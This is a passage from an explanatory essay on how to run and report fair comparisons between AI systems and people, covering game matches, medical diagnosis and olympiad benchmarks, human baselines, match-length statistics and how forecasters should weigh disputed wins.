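PC Gamer also described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it years earlier without receiving any handicap stones, even when he gave KataGo nine. Shin was the first to win an official series against KataGo, but the best-known earlier matches, Lee Sedol's in 2016 and Ke Jie's in 2017, were against AlphaGo, with no handicap. Lee did get a two-stone head start in two of his three games against the South Korean program HanDol in 2019, and he lost that series 2–1.

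### How to let opponents prepare

Before a match, organisers should give each side a fair chance to study the other. If developers use a champion's past games, the champion should receive a good number of games played by the version of the program that will compete. Games by an older version may mislead, as Kasparov's 1996 games against Deep Blue could have done. A copy of the program is better still, because the opponent can test ideas on it. The match report should state what each side received and how long it had to study it.

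The match should then last long enough for opponents to use what they learn. Several sessions with rest days between them are better than one long day, since people need time to review their games. Organisers should publish the score for each session as well as the total. If the humans' results improve over the sessions, the overall average understates how well they would do in further games.

Repeated play by people will not reveal every weakness, as KataGo's first years showed. Developers who claim that nobody can reliably beat their program should also let outsiders train an adversary against it, and should report how much computing the adversary used. A failed attack that used little computing is weak evidence that no weakness exists.

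Finally, the report should state whether the program stayed the same throughout the match. Observers cannot always tell from the moves. KataGo opened differently in its third game against Shin, but an engine can vary its openings without any change to its settings. If the developers changed anything between games, they should list each change with its date and give the results for each version separately. As with Libratus, the claim then covers both the program and the work done on it between sessions.

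## Human baselines outside games

Developers now compare AI systems with people in medicine, mathematics and software engineering, where more depends on the result than in games. A hospital may buy a diagnostic program because its maker reports that it outperforms doctors. As in a game match, the organizers of these comparisons decide what the people may look up, how long they have and what additional software runs with the model.

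### Doctors without their reference books

In June 2025 Microsoft announced a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, it correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced doctors.

Microsoft turned 304 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or program starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. Another program gives out findings only when asked, and each test adds to a virtual bill. The AI figures below come from Microsoft's paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The doctors' score comes from The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, and their costs come from TechRepublic's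 *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average bill per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 American and British doctors | 19.9 per cent | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6 per cent | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9 per cent | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5 per cent | $7,184 |

The setting that reached the headline 85 per cent accuracy cost more than twice what the doctors spent. The cheaper setting was still four times as accurate as the doctors and cost about a fifth less than they spent, so Microsoft's claims on accuracy and cost both hold for that setting.

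The dispute concerns the 21 doctors, all generalists, whom Microsoft barred from using search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists and AI. In practice, a generalist with such a patient would look things up and probably refer the patient to a specialist. The program was less restricted, since a language model learns a great deal of medical literature in training and can draw on it without looking anything up. MAI-DxO also has the model simulate a panel of doctors discussing the case, while the real doctors could not consult anyone.

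Medical Economics reported that the restrictions were meant to allow a direct comparison of performance. That is fair if the question is what each side can work out unaided. An open search engine might also have led a doctor to the published case. Microsoft acknowledged that the doctors' conditions were not typical of medical practice, that the cases were rare and complex, and that it had not tested the system in clinics. Coronis Health's *The Digital Doctor Will See You Now* reported that David Sontag, an MIT scientist and co-founder of a medical AI company, advised caution because of the missing tools.

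Reference tools would surely have raised the doctors' score, perhaps by a lot, since it is easier to recognise a rare disease on a page than to recall it. But Microsoft did not test a group of doctors with these tools, so the size of the handicap is unknown. The experiment shows that the system beat generalists who worked from memory on rare diseases. It is weak evidence about ordinary patients, because nearly everyone in the set had an unusual condition, and suspecting rare diseases too readily would do little harm to a program's score.

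The table also shows that o3 alone scored almost four times as high as the doctors, so MAI-DxO's design doesn't explain most of the headline gap. The design's main benefit was saving money, since the cheaper setting matched o3's accuracy at about 30 per cent of the cost. The doctors' handicap doesn't affect the comparison with o3.

### What an olympiad medal measures

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, who get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six, just enough for a gold medal.

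According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI wrote that it had tested its model "under the same rules as human contestants", with the same two sessions, no tools and no internet. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof. Google DeepMind's model also worked within the time limit and without tools, and the contest's own coordinators graded its answers. Five perfect solutions earn 35 points, which was the cutoff for gold that year, so a grader who deducted one point would have reduced the result to silver.

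These conditions were much closer to the students' than the previous year's. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recalled that in 2024 Google DeepMind had reached silver standard after people translated the problems into a formal language by hand. Its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* counted Terence Tao, a leading mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, among those who warned against the hype. On Mastodon, Tao imagined a national team leader who changes the format for the students. The leader might give them several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use algebra software and the internet. All six students might work on one problem together, or each might write a solution and the leader submit only the best. If no solution was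 good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone learning that it had taken part. The students would still have written every word, but a team that would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold. Tao decided not to comment on AI results unless the developers had disclosed their testing method before the competition.

The 2025 conditions dealt with time, tools and translation, but selection among several attempts is harder to rule out. Scientific American pointed out that AI models often use a "best-of-n" strategy, writing several solutions and submitting the one they grade highest.

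Suppose a program has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of five problems in one attempt. It will solve all five about once in 400 contests, since 0.3⁵ is 0.0024. Now let it make eight attempts at each problem and always submit a correct solution if it has found one. Its chance on each problem becomes

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94,

and its chance of solving all five is about 74 per cent. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the program never mistakes a bad proof for a good one, so real gains would be smaller, but the effect could easily decide the colour of a medal.

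Whether it is unfair for a program to submit the best of many attempts depends mostly on who selects it. A student may also try several approaches and cross out the bad ones, and if a program picks its own best proof, recognising a sound argument is part of its skill. If an employee picks, the result also depends on that person's mathematical skill. Even when the program picks, a hundred attempts running in parallel for four and a half hours amount to 450 hours of work. The conditions OpenAI listed covered the time limit, the tools and the graders, but not the number of attempts.

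Neither medal revealed much about how fast AI was improving. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond anything a system had solved. A contest with a few problems of intermediate difficulty would have been more informative.

The broader claim, that AI can do mathematics at this level, has held up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, Anthropic's model. An open problem has no human baseline that could be weakened. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it matters for estimating how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

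### One test, two setups

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that designs reasoning tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's launch paper, reports that humans can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a human baseline, so aimless exploring lowers it.

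According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes those who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat better than a typical person's performance. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent. "Humans can solve 100 per cent" therefore means that people can solve every game, though most individuals would fall well short of a perfect score.

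The dispute came to centre on what the model could remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) complained that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. As a result, it said, the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. OpenAI reran the public games with its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argued that testers should use these settings because its products use them.

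ARC Prize had deliberately left such settings out of its official scores, avoiding provider-specific features to keep the comparison between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent in a setup that preserves the provider's own form of memory. ARC Prize now labels and reports both kinds of score.

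The scores of later models show how much the choice matters. All the figures below are from Faisal except Claude Fable 5.2's score in the adapted setup, which is from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list does not label the setups, but its scores for the other two models match their adapted results, so Fable's is probably an adapted result too.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
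|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2 per cent | 97.7 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8 per cent | 97.5 per cent |

Fable leads Astra by about 11 points in the standard setup, and Astra leads by about two in the adapted one. (Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave Fable's standard score as 79 per cent in November, which does not change the order.) Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard one puts Astra 19 points ahead, and comparing Fable's adapted score with Astra's standard one puts Fable 27 points ahead. All four comparisons use correct numbers, but the two mixed ones reflect differences between the setups as much as between the models.

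The adapted scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models, and a two-point gap may mean nothing. The standard scores separate them, but the differences partly reflect how well each model writes notes to itself when the software deletes its thinking. The adapted score is probably more relevant to someone who wants to use a model, since the adapted setup is closer to how the product runs. It is also closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

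The list also puts GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent, from the standard setup, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95 per cent, from the adapted one. In the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, but a reader of the list might conclude that OpenAI's models improved by 92 points in two months. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives too much credit to the harness, the software around a model. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run with preserved reasoning and scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, so the adapted setup cannot produce 99.9 per cent by itself.

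With the adapted setup at its highest reasoning level, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize accepted that the model had passed human parity by this measure, though it does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize attributed that result to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

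### How common weak baselines are

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) counted how often researchers in one field chose a weak baseline, which a few famous cases can't show. Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change over space and time. Conventional programs solve these equations step by step on a grid, and many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster.

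McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles with claims of outperforming a standard numerical method on fluid equations, and 60 of them (79 per cent) used a weak baseline. They say that for a fair comparison, the two methods should reach equal accuracy or run for equal time, and the conventional method should be efficient for the problem.

Researchers can easily break the accuracy rule by accident. Suppose a network is about as accurate as a conventional solver on a grid of 64 by 64 points, but the researchers time the solver on a grid of 512 by 512. The finer grid has 64 times as many points, and the solver usually has to take time steps one-eighth as long, so it does 64 × 8 = 512 times as much work. If the network takes exactly as long as the solver would have taken on the coarse grid, the researchers will report that it is 512 times faster, even though it is no faster than a solver of about the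 same accuracy.

Some of the 60 methods may well beat a strong baseline, but articles that used a weak one have not shown it. The 79 per cent figure depends on the two researchers' judgement of what counts as weak, and other fields may do better or worse. But it is high enough that readers should assume such a claim in this field rests on a weak baseline until the article shows otherwise.

McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread reporting biases. Researchers tend to report the problems on which their method did well and leave out the rest, and studies with negative results may never appear. Tao's imaginary team does the same thing when it withdraws because its solutions are poor. Better baselines wouldn't fix this, because readers can check only the comparisons that an article includes.

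### When the people run out of time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of software tasks by timing skilled contractors as they do them. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many readers take METR's graph of time horizons as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

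The contractors' conditions affect that interpretation. Contractors are new to the software and may need two days for a task that an employee who helped write it would finish in an afternoon. The same model would have a shorter time horizon if it were measured against such employees. Pay can matter too, since someone paid by the hour has less reason to hurry than someone who gets a bonus for finishing.

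The bigger problem is that the tasks have become too short. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less. In November 2026, METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks. It also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation. Once a model can do nearly every task in a set, human completion times can no longer be used to measure the limit of its ability.

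METR can write longer tasks, but people have to do them first. Having three people do each of 50 tasks takes 1,200 hours of skilled work if the tasks are eight hours long, and about 4,000 if they are 27 hours long. With tasks a working month (160 hours) long, it would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person.

Long tasks also make it harder to decide what people may use. Programmers now routinely work with AI, so a contractor who can't use it for a month is much like Microsoft's doctors without their textbooks. If the contractor may use AI, the recorded time depends partly on the kind of system METR wants to measure and will fall whenever a better model comes out.

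## How to run and report a fair match

Most arguments about match conditions begin after the match, when it is too late to change them and everyone knows which side each condition would have helped. Organisers can avoid many of these arguments by taking eight steps in order. Engine and poker competitions already take several of these steps.

### State the claim first

Organisers should write down the claim they hope to support before they choose any conditions, because the claim determines which conditions matter, as it did with AlphaStar's speed. It should name the version of the game, the kind of opponent and the smallest margin that would count as success. This costs no money, but developers can no longer choose the most flattering claim once they know the score.

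Robot soccer shows why this step is harder than it looks. RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, aims to produce a robot team that can beat the best human team by 2050. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The human in the loop* that the current FIFA rules do not limit the size or shape of players. Engineers could therefore win with a goalkeeper that fills the whole goal, or an attacker that fires the ball from a cannon, but nobody would be impressed.

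Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010), in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, looked for rules that would keep the game recognisable. By Rossi and colleagues' account, they proposed that robots should not be too fast, strong or precise to seem human-like, and that teammates should differ somewhat in ability and communicate only with sounds people can hear. They also wanted robot coaches to work under similar conditions to human ones. If robots won under such rules, most people would agree that they had won at soccer. Organisers of other matches can ask experienced players beforehand whether a win under the proposed rules would count. The players may disagree, but the organisers will hear the main objections in time to act on them.

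### Publish the conditions in advance

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies that give advice on evaluating AI and collected 730 items from them. It recommends registering the protocol, which means publishing the plan before the test. Developers who do this cannot quietly drop a match that went badly or choose a statistical test to suit the result. Registration would have settled, for example, whether a one-tailed test was appropriate for Pluribus.

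The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) rules of about 2018 set match conditions in detail. Each engine could use up to 43 processor cores and 16 GB of main hash memory, and could not calculate during its opponent's turn. The organisers removed the engines' own opening books and disqualified any engine with a hidden one. From move 35, they declared a draw if both engines had rated the position within 0.08 pawns of equal for five moves.

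Publishing the exact match conditions in advance lets developers prepare for them. A program that has trained on one map, or on 50 known openings, may play badly on others. Organisers can instead publish how they will choose the maps or openings and reveal the choices later. TCEC uses a new set of 50 openings for each season's finals and then retires it.

A well-planned match can still be run badly. *Evaluation Cards* found that existing advice concentrates on disclosure and gives much less guidance on carrying out an evaluation. In 2016 the organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which tested poker programs from 2006 to 2017, ran extra matches to separate the top four programs. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, then announced that all these matches had used the same sequence of cards, because he had generated random numbers in the wrong format for the dealing software. In effect,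 he wrote, the sample size was two. A member of the poker-programming community had noticed the mistake, which is a good reason to publish the full record of play as well as the plan. The competition's logs are free to download, according to *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023).

### Let the opponent approve its own setup

A rival's developers know its settings best, so TCEC uses the settings that each engine's developers request and leaves the rest at their defaults. DeepMind, by contrast, chose Stockfish's settings itself in 2017.

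In a more recent case, the 2026 TCEC final, both teams approved a fix during the match. Stockfish was playing Reckless, a first-time finalist. Chessdom's *When Code Meets Class* reported that spectators noticed Reckless running at about half its earlier speed. Tests pointed to a newer compiler, the software that turns a program's source code into instructions for the machine. Both teams agreed to discard the games already played and restart from game one, with Reckless recompiled but otherwise unchanged. Stockfish won the restarted match 59–41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, so the slowdown cannot explain the defeat.

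Seeking the developers' approval also gives them a chance to stall or demand favours. A deadline limits that risk. If they do not answer by then, the organisers can use the settings in the engine's public documentation and say so in the report.

Human players should approve the interface, practice time, breaks and pay. People hired for a baseline usually have nobody to negotiate for them, so researchers should run a short paid trial and ask participants what held them back.

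### Take interface limits from measurements

In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) based a speed limit on human reaction times. They worked at the South Korean games company NCSOFT and built programs for one-on-one duels of up to three minutes in the game Blade & Soul. They delayed the programs' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, which they gave as the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides played the same character class, out of the game's 11, with the same skills.

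The researchers trained three versions with different rewards. The aggressive version lost points as time passed and when it stood far from its opponent. The defensive version had neither penalty and put more weight on its own health than on damaging the opponent. The balanced version had small penalties.

Two former world champions tested all three versions. Three other professionals then played them in the Blind Match at the game's 2018 world championship. The table gives the programs' wins first.

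| Opponent | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First former champion | 5–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 | 8–4 |
| Second former champion | 4–0 | 2–4 | 4–1 | 10–5 |
| Three professionals, Blind Match | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 3–4 |
| Total | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 | 21–13 |

The abstract reports a win rate of 62 per cent (21 of 34 games). With so few games, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 78 per cent. The former champions could also play each version as often as they liked, so the overall rate depends on their choices. The paper's conclusion that the programs competed evenly with professionals is therefore better supported than the 62 per cent figure.

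The aggressive version did much better than the other two. Two equal players would produce a score as lopsided as its 11–1 less than once in 100 matches. The researchers had given all three versions the same 230-millisecond delay, so reaction time cannot explain why only this one dominated. In interviews after the first tests, they learned that people often need a pause between exchanges, which this version never allowed. Its ability to attack without rest seems to have mattered more than reaction time.

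Organisers should record professionals in the situations where the machine is likely to gain most, and over short periods as well as whole games. They should copy the spread of human reaction times, not just the average, and publish the measurements. Oh and colleagues gave the 230-millisecond figure without explaining how they measured it. Recording players takes time, and changing a limit late may mean retraining the program.

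### Choose the number of games from the expected margin

A match should be long enough to detect the smallest margin that would support the claim. Suppose organisers want to detect an edge of 50 Elo. The stronger side should then score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 0.571

of the points, which is 0.071 above an even result. The number of games needed is roughly

games = (*k* × spread of results per game ÷ 0.071)²

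If there are no draws, every game scores 0 or 1, and the spread (the standard deviation) is 0.49. If 77 per cent of games are draws, most games score half a point, and the spread is only 0.23. The value of *k* depends on how sure the organisers want to be. With *k* = 1.96, a match that goes exactly as expected just reaches significance at the 5 per cent level. But about half of matches go worse than expected, so the better player would have only an even chance of a significant win. Setting *k* to 2.8 raises that chance to 80 per cent, and 3.24 to 90 per cent.

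| Chance of detecting a 50-Elo edge | Games with no draws | Games with 77 per cent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 185 | 40 |
| 80 per cent | 380 | 80 |
| 90 per cent | 500 | 110 |

Measuring the size of the edge takes far more games than detecting it. To estimate it to within 10 Elo, the organisers would need about 4,700 games without draws, or 1,000 with them.

Draws reduce the number of games needed because they make the score vary less by chance. In 100 games without draws, a 50-Elo edge means about 57 wins and 43 losses. With 77 draws, it means about 19 wins and 4 or 5 losses. The stronger side leads by about 14 wins in both cases, but a lead of that size is much less likely to arise by chance in 23 decisive games than in 100.

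Organisers should not aim for more draws, however, because draws also shrink the stronger side's advantage. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* page describes an experiment in which the engine Komodo played a copy of itself that had twice the thinking time. At the fastest speed, 49 per cent of games were draws and the extra time was worth 144 Elo. At the slowest, 77 per cent were draws and the extra time was worth 51 Elo. By the formula above, it would usually take about 20 games to detect the first difference and about 80 to detect the second.

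TCEC's organisers choose openings that favour one side because, if 95 of the 100 games in a final were draws, the champion might win by three games to two, mostly through luck. Each engine plays both sides of every opening. Draws in the final fell from 81 in 2019 to 36 in 2026, probably in large part because the openings became more lopsided.

With these openings, the favoured side may win both games of a pair, which then ends 1–1 and separates the engines no better than two draws would. A formula that treats the games as independent counts these as two decisive results and so exaggerates the role of luck. Stockfish's developers instead count pairs of games, with five possible scores from two losses to two wins. *Fishtest Mathematics*, their guide to testing, reports that this saves a lot of computing.

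Organisers also use sequential tests, which have no fixed length. After each game, software calculates how much better the results so far fit one hypothesis, such as "50 Elo stronger", than another, such as "equal". If the organisers allow a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting either hypothesis, they stop when one fits about 19 times better than the other. On average, this takes about half as many games as a fixed-length match with the same risks. The organisers must set the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the preferred side is ahead would produce many false wins.

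Poker needs far more games. If the standard deviation is 14 big blinds per hand, detecting an advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands with 80 per cent probability takes about 600,000 hands, so variance reduction is usually essential. *Game Arena* (2026), a set of contests between language models, uses mirrored deals and 20,000 hands for each pair of models, compared with fewer than 4,000 hands per model in two earlier benchmarks. If the standard deviation is 10 big blinds per hand, the margin of error is still 14 big blinds per 100 hands, which is small enough to separate a strong model from a weak one but not two similar ones.

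### Change one disputed condition at a time

If organisers change the clock, the memory and the opening book together, they cannot tell which change affected the score. A better method is to play a main match and then repeat it with a single condition changed each time, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero in 2018. With five disputed conditions, this takes six matches, while testing every combination would take 32.

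Changing one condition at a time can miss combined effects. For example, a small hash table might do more harm when an engine also has a long time to think. One extra match with all the conditions changed together shows whether the separate effects add up.

Chance affects both scores in these comparisons, so detecting a 50-Elo change between two matches takes about twice as many games per match as the table gives.

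People cannot play as many games as programs can, so organisers can alternate the two conditions being compared within one match, so that tiredness and learning affect both about equally. They can also test a condition on programs alone, as Vinyals and colleagues did when they measured how much a camera weakened their program against StarCraft's built-in bot. This takes fewer resources, but a condition that matters little against a bot may matter more against a person.

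### Open the system to public play

A few invited experts may miss a weakness that thousands of players would find. In OpenAI's Arena, a team beat OpenAI Five repeatedly, but thousands of the games were against opponents too weak to test it.

Developers should offer the same version that played the match, with learning switched off, and keep it available long enough for people to study their losses. A prize for winning several games in a row would encourage strong players to look for repeatable weaknesses. The report should give separate results for the strongest players and for those who played many games.

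Some developers will refuse public access because it takes computing and staff time and can reveal commercial secrets. They can still publish all the game records and let a few outside experts play against the program for several weeks.

### Print the conditions beside the headline

Most readers see only the headline, so it should include the conditions that critics are most likely to dispute. For the fighting-game programs, the headline could be "AI wins 21 of 34 duels against five professionals, with one character class and a reaction delay", which is less exciting than "AI beats professional gamers" but would not need correcting later.

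The Annual Computer Poker Competition set a good example in one list of results, where it noted beside the winners which leading programs did not differ by a statistically significant margin.

Researchers have begun to write reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, but its rules for human baselines would suit almost any comparison. Under its rules, a report should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, their results, the conditions they worked under and any important differences from the AI's test. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) is a questionnaire about how an evaluation works, which its developers tried out on three well-known AI benchmarks. Reporting these details doesn't strengthen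 a weak baseline, but it helps readers judge how weak it is.

### If no match can be completely fair

Making a match fairer can still be worthwhile even if, as Canaan and colleagues argue, no match between a person and a machine can be completely fair. Their argument counts against treating a win as proof of human-level intelligence, but it has less force against the claim that a program is stronger than its opponent at a particular game.

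When people disagree about which match conditions are fair, organisers can play one match with every disputed condition in the program's favour and another with every one in the opponent's favour. If the program wins both, the dispute matters little, because the program should also win under any compromise between the two. If it wins only the first, the claim depends on which conditions the reader accepts, and further matches under conditions in between can show where the result changes.

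AlphaZero's matches at time odds and KataGo's games against people, with and without handicap stones, were not fair in every respect, but each set of results narrows the estimate of the gap in strength between the players.

This method requires organisers to know whom each condition favours, and they may not. OpenAI, for example, gave two explanations for banning illusions in Dota 2 that implied opposite answers. When organisers don't know, they have to test both settings and let the program train properly under each one, which DeepMind may not have done before AlphaStar's live game with a camera interface.

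Canaan and colleagues point out that a prominent result, even from an unequal match, often leads to research on systems that need less practice, less human expertise or less extreme reaction speed. This happened with AlphaStar between its two announcements in 2019.

### Abilities that limits can hide

Limits on a machine also have drawbacks. Canaan and colleagues note that taking very many actions a minute, or using more information than a person could process, may seem unfair in a game but be extremely desirable in a real task. They cite Haomiao Huang, who argued that it was good for AlphaStar to find strategies that made the most of its advantages, because DeepMind wanted to develop methods for real problems. They also warn against requiring human-like input in every experiment, since research on playing video games would then have to wait until computer vision was essentially solved.

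Testing an AI only under restrictions can leave out what people need to know. Anyone assessing the danger from an AI that attacks computer networks, for example, needs to know how well it works at full speed, because attackers will not slow it down. Organisers should run both the restricted and unrestricted versions if they can, report both scores, and use the headline for the score that matches their claim.

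### A form of conditions

Organisers can complete most of the form below before the first game. The answers describe the Blade & Soul matches and, except for the margin of error, come from Oh and colleagues' paper. The form marks any question the paper doesn't answer, because a missing answer may point to a condition that favoured one side.

| Question | Blade & Soul programs against professionals, 2018 |
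|---|---|
| What is the claim? | The programs competed evenly with professional players and won 62 per cent of games |
| Which version of the game? | One-on-one duels of up to three minutes; one class out of 11; identical skills |
| Which AI system? | Three versions, each with two weeks of training, equal to about four years of play |
| Did it change between games? | Not stated |
| Who were the opponents? | Two former world champions in the first tests; three other professionals in the Blind Match |
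| Who approved the conditions? | The researchers chose them; no mention of the players' approval |
| What did each side see? | Programs: game data, including distances and the waiting time for every skill. People: the game as normal players see it |
| How fast could each side act? | Programs: a decision every 0.1 seconds, with an average delay of 230 milliseconds. People: no added limit |
| Where did the limit come from? | The professionals' average reaction time; method of measurement not stated |
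| How could each side prepare? | The former champions could play as many test games as they wanted; preparation for the Blind Match not stated |
| What did the players stand to win? | Not stated |
| How many games, and who decided? | 27 test games, with the number left to the players; seven in the Blind Match |
| What was the score? | Tests 18–9; Blind Match 3–4; total 21–13 |
| What was the score for each version? | Aggressive 11–1; balanced 5–7; defensive 5–5 |
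| What is the margin of error? | About 45 to 78 per cent for the overall win rate, if the games were independent |
| Which disputed conditions did the researchers vary? | None against people; no games without the delay or with other classes |
| Could the public play the system? | No public play reported |
| Which records are available? | A video of highlights |

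## How to use a match result in a forecast

A forecaster who hears that an AI has beaten a champion can credit the AI with an ability too early, because the headline left out conditions that helped it win. Ignoring the win altogether because of those conditions is also a mistake. They make the win weaker evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief using new evidence, helps estimate how much weaker.

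### How much a disputed win should count

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster thinks an AI is equally likely to be stronger or weaker than its opponent under ordinary conditions. If it is stronger, it will win the match 90 per cent of the time. If it is weaker and the match is fair, it will win 5 per cent of the time, by luck. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a win = odds before × (chance of a win if stronger ÷ chance of a win if weaker)

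Before the match, the odds that the AI is stronger are 1 to 1. A win multiplies those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, which is 18, so they become 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

If the conditions favour the AI so much that a weaker one would win half the time, the ratio falls to 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8, and the probability after a win is 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 64 per cent. The win still justifies raising the forecast from 50 per cent, but by much less than a fair win would. A reader who believed the headline and later learns about the conditions should lower the forecast from 95 per cent to 64.

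The updated forecast also depends on the starting belief. A forecaster who began at 20 per cent should reach about 82 per cent after the fair win but only 31 per cent after the other win.

Several wins under the same conditions add less evidence than they seem to. AlphaStar won ten games in a row, and multiplying the odds by 1.8 for each win would raise them more than 350-fold. But if its speed could let a weaker player win one of those games, it could probably do the same in the rest.

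Testers can sometimes measure this figure instead of guessing 50 per cent. Hair's test suggests that an engine no better than a well-configured Stockfish would probably also have won DeepMind's 2017 match, so the win was poor evidence that AlphaZero was the stronger program. It was still good evidence that a self-taught program had come close to the best engine, and anyone who dismissed the match entirely would have been unprepared for the 2018 results.

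### How long the better result took

In four of the contests, a better-supported result followed the disputed one.

| Program | Disputed result | Better-supported result | Delay | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, then Libratus | May 2015: a loss that its university called a "statistical tie" | January 2017: Libratus won clearly over 120,000 hands | About 20 months | Very large or small numbers of chips; tables with more than two players |
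| AlphaZero | December 2017: beat Stockfish on poor settings | December 2018: DeepMind published wins on championship settings | 12 months | Engines newer than January 2018; randomly drawn openings; matches run by outsiders |
| OpenAI Five | August 2018: lost twice at The International | April 2019: beat OG 2–0 | 8 months | The other 100 heroes; illusions and summoned units; a long series against one professional team |
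| AlphaStar | January 2019: DeepMind announced ten wins with a raw interface | October 2019: reached Grandmaster with a camera and tighter speed limits | 9 months | Playing from screen images; a long series against the best players |

The average delay is about a year. Someone who responded to each disputed result by predicting that the AI was many years from an undisputed win would have been wrong about poker, chess, and Dota 2 with 17 heroes. Irpan similarly wrote in April 2019 that going from semi-professional to professional level mostly takes training time and steady small improvements.

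A later success shows that the ability was close, but it doesn't prove that the earlier claim was true when the developers made it. Libratus was a new program, and OpenAI Five had eight times as much training by the time it played OG. AlphaStar's second result also supported a smaller claim than its first, since DeepMind had announced victory over a top professional in January and Grandmaster level in October.

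The delays also include the time developers took to write up their work. DeepMind replayed the AlphaZero match in early 2018 but published the results in December.

A more serious flaw in the table is that it could include a contest only if somebody produced a second result. Suppose ten developers announce disputed wins, four try again and succeed within a year, and the other six move on to other work. A table of second results would show a delay of about a year and omit the six. In a real case, IBM retired Deep Blue, and the fairer win came nine years later from a different company's program.

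The same thing happened to the harder versions of the claims in the table. Scientific American reported that the final AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player, but that DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete. In early 2019 Korzekwa had asked 20 acquaintances and colleagues when a program would be clearly better than the best players while seeing only the screen and acting at human speed. Their median answer was two years. He later wrote that he had not worded his questions carefully enough to infer much from the answers. The respondents may have been right about what a team that kept trying could do, but DeepMind had stopped.

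A forecaster should estimate both the chance that anyone will hold a fairer match and the chance that the AI would win it. If those are 50 and 80 per cent, the chance of a win in a fairer match is 40 per cent, even though the AI would probably win if the match were held.

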